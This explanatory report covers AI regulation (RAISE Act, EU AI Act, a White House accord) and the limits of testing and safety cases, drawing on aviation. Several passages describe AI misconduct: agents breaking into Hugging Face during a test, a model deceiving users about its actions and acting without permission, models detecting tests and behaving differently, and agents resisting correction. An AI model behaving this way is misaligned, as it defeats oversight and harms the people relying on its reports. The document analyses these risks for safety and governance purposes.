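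New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. In November 2025 a political fund backed by technology investors had chosen Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, as its first target. The fund's campaign shows how strongly parts of the industry opposed him, but it doesn't prove who got the ban removed.

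The audits Illinois requires from 2028 are the closest American match to the independent review that 89% of respondents support in national polls. Because the polls are national, they don't show that Illinois legislators were responding to their own voters. An audit could mean anything from testing a model to checking that a company has followed its own written procedures.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

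The Commission's original 2021 proposal cites advice from an expert group and a public consultation with 1,215 responses. Many of those came from companies and organisations, so the consultation wasn't a poll of public opinion. Documents obtained by *Time* magazine in 2023 show that OpenAI had argued against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, and the final law doesn't treat them that way.

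The EU has postponed the rules that matter most for ordinary accidents. The Act lists software that ranks emergency patients as high-risk, so the invented triage system would need risk management, human oversight and accurate records. The deadline for meeting these requirements was August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In 2025, more than 40 European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is a fair reason for some delay.

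On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". This is roughly the voluntary approach that voters rejected in AIPI's June poll, in which 65% preferred required government review and 22% preferred voluntary review.

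The accord came after the break-ins, and after company leaders had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump had resisted a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, but both sides could accept an accord that was voluntary. The timing alone can't show whether the incidents, the companies or worried voters mattered most.

The popular off switch may have a better chance in Congress than it had in California. According to the Russian news site АПН's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), members of both parties have backed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or restrict a model after a loss of control. The department could issue the order only if the incident involved at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in damage, or an attempt by the model to hide its shutdown mechanisms. The article appeared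 in July, about a week after news of the Hugging Face attack. A week is very little time to write a bill, so the attack may have drawn attention to the bill without being the reason for it.

### Are existing regulators and courts enough?

Opponents of new AI laws argue that most dangerous uses of AI are already regulated. Aviation authorities can refuse to certify an aircraft whatever kind of software it contains, and medical regulators can do the same for a dosing system. These regulators know how people use the equipment and what happens when it fails, while a new AI office would have to learn this for every industry. Extra rules could also make companies spend money on paperwork instead of engineering.

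This argument is strong for accidents like those of the Therac-25 or the 737 MAX. The new American laws on frontier models do little about such accidents because they mostly exclude ordinary malfunctions. If the triage software killed four patients, a medical regulator would probably be more useful than California's catastrophe law. Stronger sector regulators might therefore do more than a general AI law to prevent the most likely kinds of accident, although pollsters seldom ask about such regulators.

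Even without a new AI law, victims can sue over negligence or a defective product, as the families in the chatbot cases have done. New EU rules that apply from December 2026 explicitly count software as a product. They also let a court presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult for a victim to prove.

But liability works badly when the harm is greater than a company could pay for. "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), by the legal scholar Steven Shavell, analyses this. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cause $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though removing the risk would be worth 50 times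 as much to society. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

Sector regulators have a different weakness, since none is responsible for general-purpose agents. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital's network, the hospital's regulator could have investigated any deaths, but it would have had no authority over how OpenAI ran the test.

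## Can anyone show that an AI system is safe enough?

No developer has shown that a general-purpose AI system is as safe as a commercial flight, the standard that nearly all Australians in the SARA survey wanted. One reason is that tests can't confirm a very small risk in a reasonable time, whether or not the software uses AI. Aircraft makers deal with this by combining tests with strict design rules and the lessons of past accidents. AI developers have started to use another method from dangerous industries, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

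### How aviation earns its confidence

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that the failure of a part won't bring it down. American makers can follow the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide that assumes any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it has been. Such a failure must not be catastrophic. The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, a much lower threshold than American AI laws use for a catastrophe.

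Engineers usually need several techniques to meet this rule. They install backups, such as a second engine or hydraulic system, and keep them away from the originals so that one fire can't disable both. They add warnings for the crew, procedures to follow after a failure, and margins for conditions nobody foresaw. The FAA counts several failures as one unless the maker can show that they are independent, so two copies of the same faulty part don't count as protection against that fault.

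A catastrophic failure must also be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen in the working life of all aircraft of that type. The limit is usually one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this number comes from the goal for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each one can have only a hundredth of that risk, or one in a billion.

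Even this target allows some accidents. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years flies 90 million hours. If all 100 failures only just met the target, each would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time, and the fleet would have nine fatal accidents on average.

The FAA introduced such numbers in 1982, as aircraft became more complex, and it still treats them as a supplement to engineering judgement. They suit parts that wear out, such as pumps, because engineers can measure how often they fail. Software fails because of mistakes that are there from the start, not because of wear, so makers rely on what the FAA calls development assurance, a planned series of checks for errors in what engineers specified, designed and built. These checks give regulators good reason to trust the software, but not a measured failure rate.

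Certification can go wrong, as it did with the 737 MAX, but the aviation industry also learns from its accidents. Hassan Shahidi, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, explains in *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* in The Straits Times that international rules direct investigators to find out what happened and stop it from happening again, not to assign blame. After the MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond, and the 2024 guide does so.

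### What testing can prove

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the chance of failure in one trial is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The tester sets this equal to 0.05 to find the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. When *n* is large, that rate is very close to 3/*n*.

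If the hospital's dosing system gets 10,000 prescriptions right in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 3,333. At that rate, a group of hospitals that issued a million prescriptions a year would get about 300 wrong. To support a claim that the risk is below one in 30 million, the figure SARA's researchers gave for a flight, the system would need about 90 million trials without a failure, or about 142 million with one failure.

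If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had just one conversation a week, OpenAI would collect ninety million trials in less than a day. But somebody would have to notice every failure, and the company would be testing on the public. That may be tolerable for small, easily spotted mistakes, though it makes no sense for loss of control, where the first failed trial could be catastrophic.

Driverless cars need far more testing to show that they are safe than developers can do before selling them. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show that they match the 2013 record of human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

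| What the test would have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody is injured | 3.9 million | About two months |
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 5 billion | About 230 years |
| The cars' death rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

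The injury figure applies their formula to their injury rate, and the 5 billion miles is RAND's estimate as quoted in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). That paper criticises RAND, Volvo and the technology company Mobileye for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with ten or fewer fatal crashes. Better statistics could shorten some of these tests, but they can't extract much information from a record with hardly any deaths. If nobody had died in the 56.7 million miles that Waymo studied, the rule of three would have ruled out only death rates above about five times the human rate in RAND's report.

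The figures for aircraft software are far worse. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, an early 1990s NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running one copy, it would take 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

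Butler and Finelli then considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they found and predicting future reliability from the rate of improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If it kept improving at that pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. They found, however, that a test could take little more than a year if a program handles only one input a day and testers can try ten a second. Even then, somebody must work out the right answer to every test, which often takes longer than running it.

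Backup software doesn't solve the problem, because programs written by different people may not fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Some parts of the task were harder, and different people got them wrong.

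Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in 1993. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for *t* hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so a program that has run perfectly for a year has only an even chance of getting through the next one. Knowing that the programmers were careful or that similar programs have worked well can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify a claim thousands of times stronger than the test results. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify as "relatively modest".

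Measurement can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He thinks they should do so where they can, because a company that merely follows a standard may miss ways to reduce a risk. British safety law would require it to use any that were reasonably practicable.

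### Why general-purpose AI makes this harder

Test results apply only to the kind of use the tests represent. A flight-control program receives a known set of measurements, such as speed and altitude, so engineers can choose a realistic range of tests. But a general-purpose agent might do a company's accounts and then reorganise its network. Nobody has a full list of its future tasks, so engineers can't choose tests for it in the same way. Even 90 million successful office tasks would be little evidence that the agent is safe to use in a chemical plant.

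The results also go out of date when the developer changes the model, since a new version can be less safe. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI's tests caught the problem, but anyone relying on the previous model's results would have overestimated the new model's safety.

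Copies of the same model also share its blind spots, so under the FAA's rule their failures would count as one. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that tests of a single model can miss accidents that several models cause together. It adds that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, has fundamental limits, and that companies have not rigorously justified the numerical thresholds in their safety policies.

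The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with ordinary software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers planned the cheating, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests during its training without anyone intending it.

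More testing does not help with such a model. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test but goes beyond its instructions in one real task out of 1,000. It could pass 90 million tests and then do something unauthorised 1,000 times in its first million real tasks. The rule of three would have given the developer a misleadingly low upper limit on the failure rate, because it assumes that tests are a fair sample of real use.

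### How a safety case works

A safety case lets engineers combine test results with other reasons for confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation.

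The hypothetical triage software shows how this could work for AI. Suppose the hospital claims that patients with blood poisoning are less likely to wait too long with the software than without it, provided that a nurse confirms every ranking. In the hospital's records, nurses working alone ranked one such patient in 200 too low. The hospital divides its main claim into three smaller ones:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
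|---|---|---|---|
| The software ranks these patients correctly when it has all their results | It has learned to recognise blood poisoning | It ranked none of 3,000 past patients too low | It could still be wrong about one in 1,000, and future patients may differ |
| Staff will know if blood test results stop arriving | A separate program watches the connection and sounds an alarm | Engineers cut the connection 300 times, and the alarm sounded every time | It could still miss one failure in 100, and nobody tested late or mislabelled results |
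| Nurses catch wrong rankings | They have enough time to check each patient | They caught 45 of 50 errors that managers planted | They may check less carefully after months without an error |

The hospital can now make a rough calculation. Suppose the connection fails five times a year, the alarm misses one failure in 100, and the nurse misses one in ten. A failure will then get past both about once in 200 years. But this assumes that the alarm and the nurse fail independently. If the same computer breakdown silences the alarm and leaves the nurse too busy to check, the figure could be closer to once in 20 years. A good reviewer would spot this and might ask for a battery-powered alarm or an extra nurse.

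The written argument also shows when the hospital must stop relying on it. A software update would invalidate the first two rows until engineers repeated the tests, and a staff cut would undermine the third. In the invented accident that killed four patients, the software had just been updated and a manager had dropped the nurse's check. Either change should have led the hospital to reopen its safety case.

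This example is manageable because the software does one job in one place. For a general-purpose model, a developer can't write a row for every use. The developer can instead argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument is the simplest, but it weakens as models improve. The third depends heavily on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

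### Safety cases in 2025 and 2026

The early safety cases for AI were mostly trial runs. In January 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Redwood Research published a sketch of one for an imaginary AI agent working inside a company. They argued that safeguards would hold even if the agent tried to get round them. In a pilot report published in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models to be very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every step of the argument.

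OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that making these as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

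Making the safety argument earlier, during training, makes sense because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any release. Under the proposal, developers would secure training environments, monitor what models do and keep records that nobody can alter. They would also track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work must stop, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. But these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people are using the model.

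OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had started to use safety cases by 18 November. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. It relies more on alignment later, when the model has wider access. The argument for safety therefore depends most on the model's good behaviour when the model could do the most damage, although monitoring continues.

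On 30 November, OpenAI proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building systems above an agreed level of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as in aviation. But "sufficient" still has to be defined, and OpenAI has an interest in common limits because it lost ground to competitors when it paused in September.

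Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's plan for training would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if the company really carried it out. That seems fair, because even an imperfect safety case gives reviewers specific claims to check, unlike a company's general assurance that it takes safety seriously.

### Can developers assess themselves?

A safety case can fail because the people writing it already believe the system is safe and look for evidence that supports that belief. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the danger and that the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the work. It had also left many hazards unresolved. Leveson argues that engineers should instead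 try to show that a system is unsafe, because people are much better at finding problems when that is their job.

AI companies could give that job to a separate team, but employees may hesitate to block a product their company depends on. OpenAI may refer decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. These checks are useful, but they are all inside the organisation. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and calls for independent assessment.

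Outside evaluators can supply better evidence because they have less reason to want a particular answer. They can repeat the developer's tests, design ones that the developer didn't think of, and independently review the developer's argument that the system is safe. However, they may learn little about training from a short visit just before release, and the company may decide what they can see. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company throughout development, would have more time and better access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them.

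Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions, especially if it pays them. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but it failed to check the work properly. Reviewers therefore need secure funding, the right to publish their findings and somebody outside the company who must act on them. In the three older company policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by outsiders or boards.

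There is still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). OpenAI has proposed international technical standards but doesn't intend them as a system for licensing or approving models. National governments would decide whether to write them into law, and some American states have begun to do this with audits. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. An evaluator who finds a serious problem before then may have to rely on the company's willingness to delay.

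### How much doubt is left?

Even honest reviewers can find it hard to say how much they doubt an argument. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed why such doubt matters when the estimated risk is very small. Suppose a safety case gives a yearly risk of disaster of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the risk is really one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 90,000, or 11 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. There was the same reason to be suspicious of AECL's claim that the Therac-25 had a one in 100 billion chance of selecting the wrong energy.

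Nobody knows how often safety cases for AI contain serious mistakes, so the 1% figure is only an illustration. But it is hard to see how a reviewer could be 99.9999% sure of an argument about a kind of system that has existed for only a few years. A safety case for a general-purpose model can support running a limited trial, but not yet a claim that the risk of catastrophe is one in 30 million.

Staged release lets a developer act despite this doubt. The developer gives the system to a few users, looks for failures and then expands. By the rule of three, after 10,000 uses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 3,333, so a second stage with 100,000 uses could bring 30 failures. That may be acceptable if a failure means a badly worded letter. If a failure could kill a patient, a hospital might limit the second stage to about 3,300 uses, so that even at the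 one in 3,333 rate it would expect no more than one failure.

This approach works well for the dosing system, because mistakes would probably affect one patient at a time and doctors could switch the system off. It is much weaker against an agent that behaves well until it has enough access to resist correction. A clean record in the early stages would then be little evidence of how the agent would behave in later ones, so the developer would need independent limits on what it could reach at every stage.
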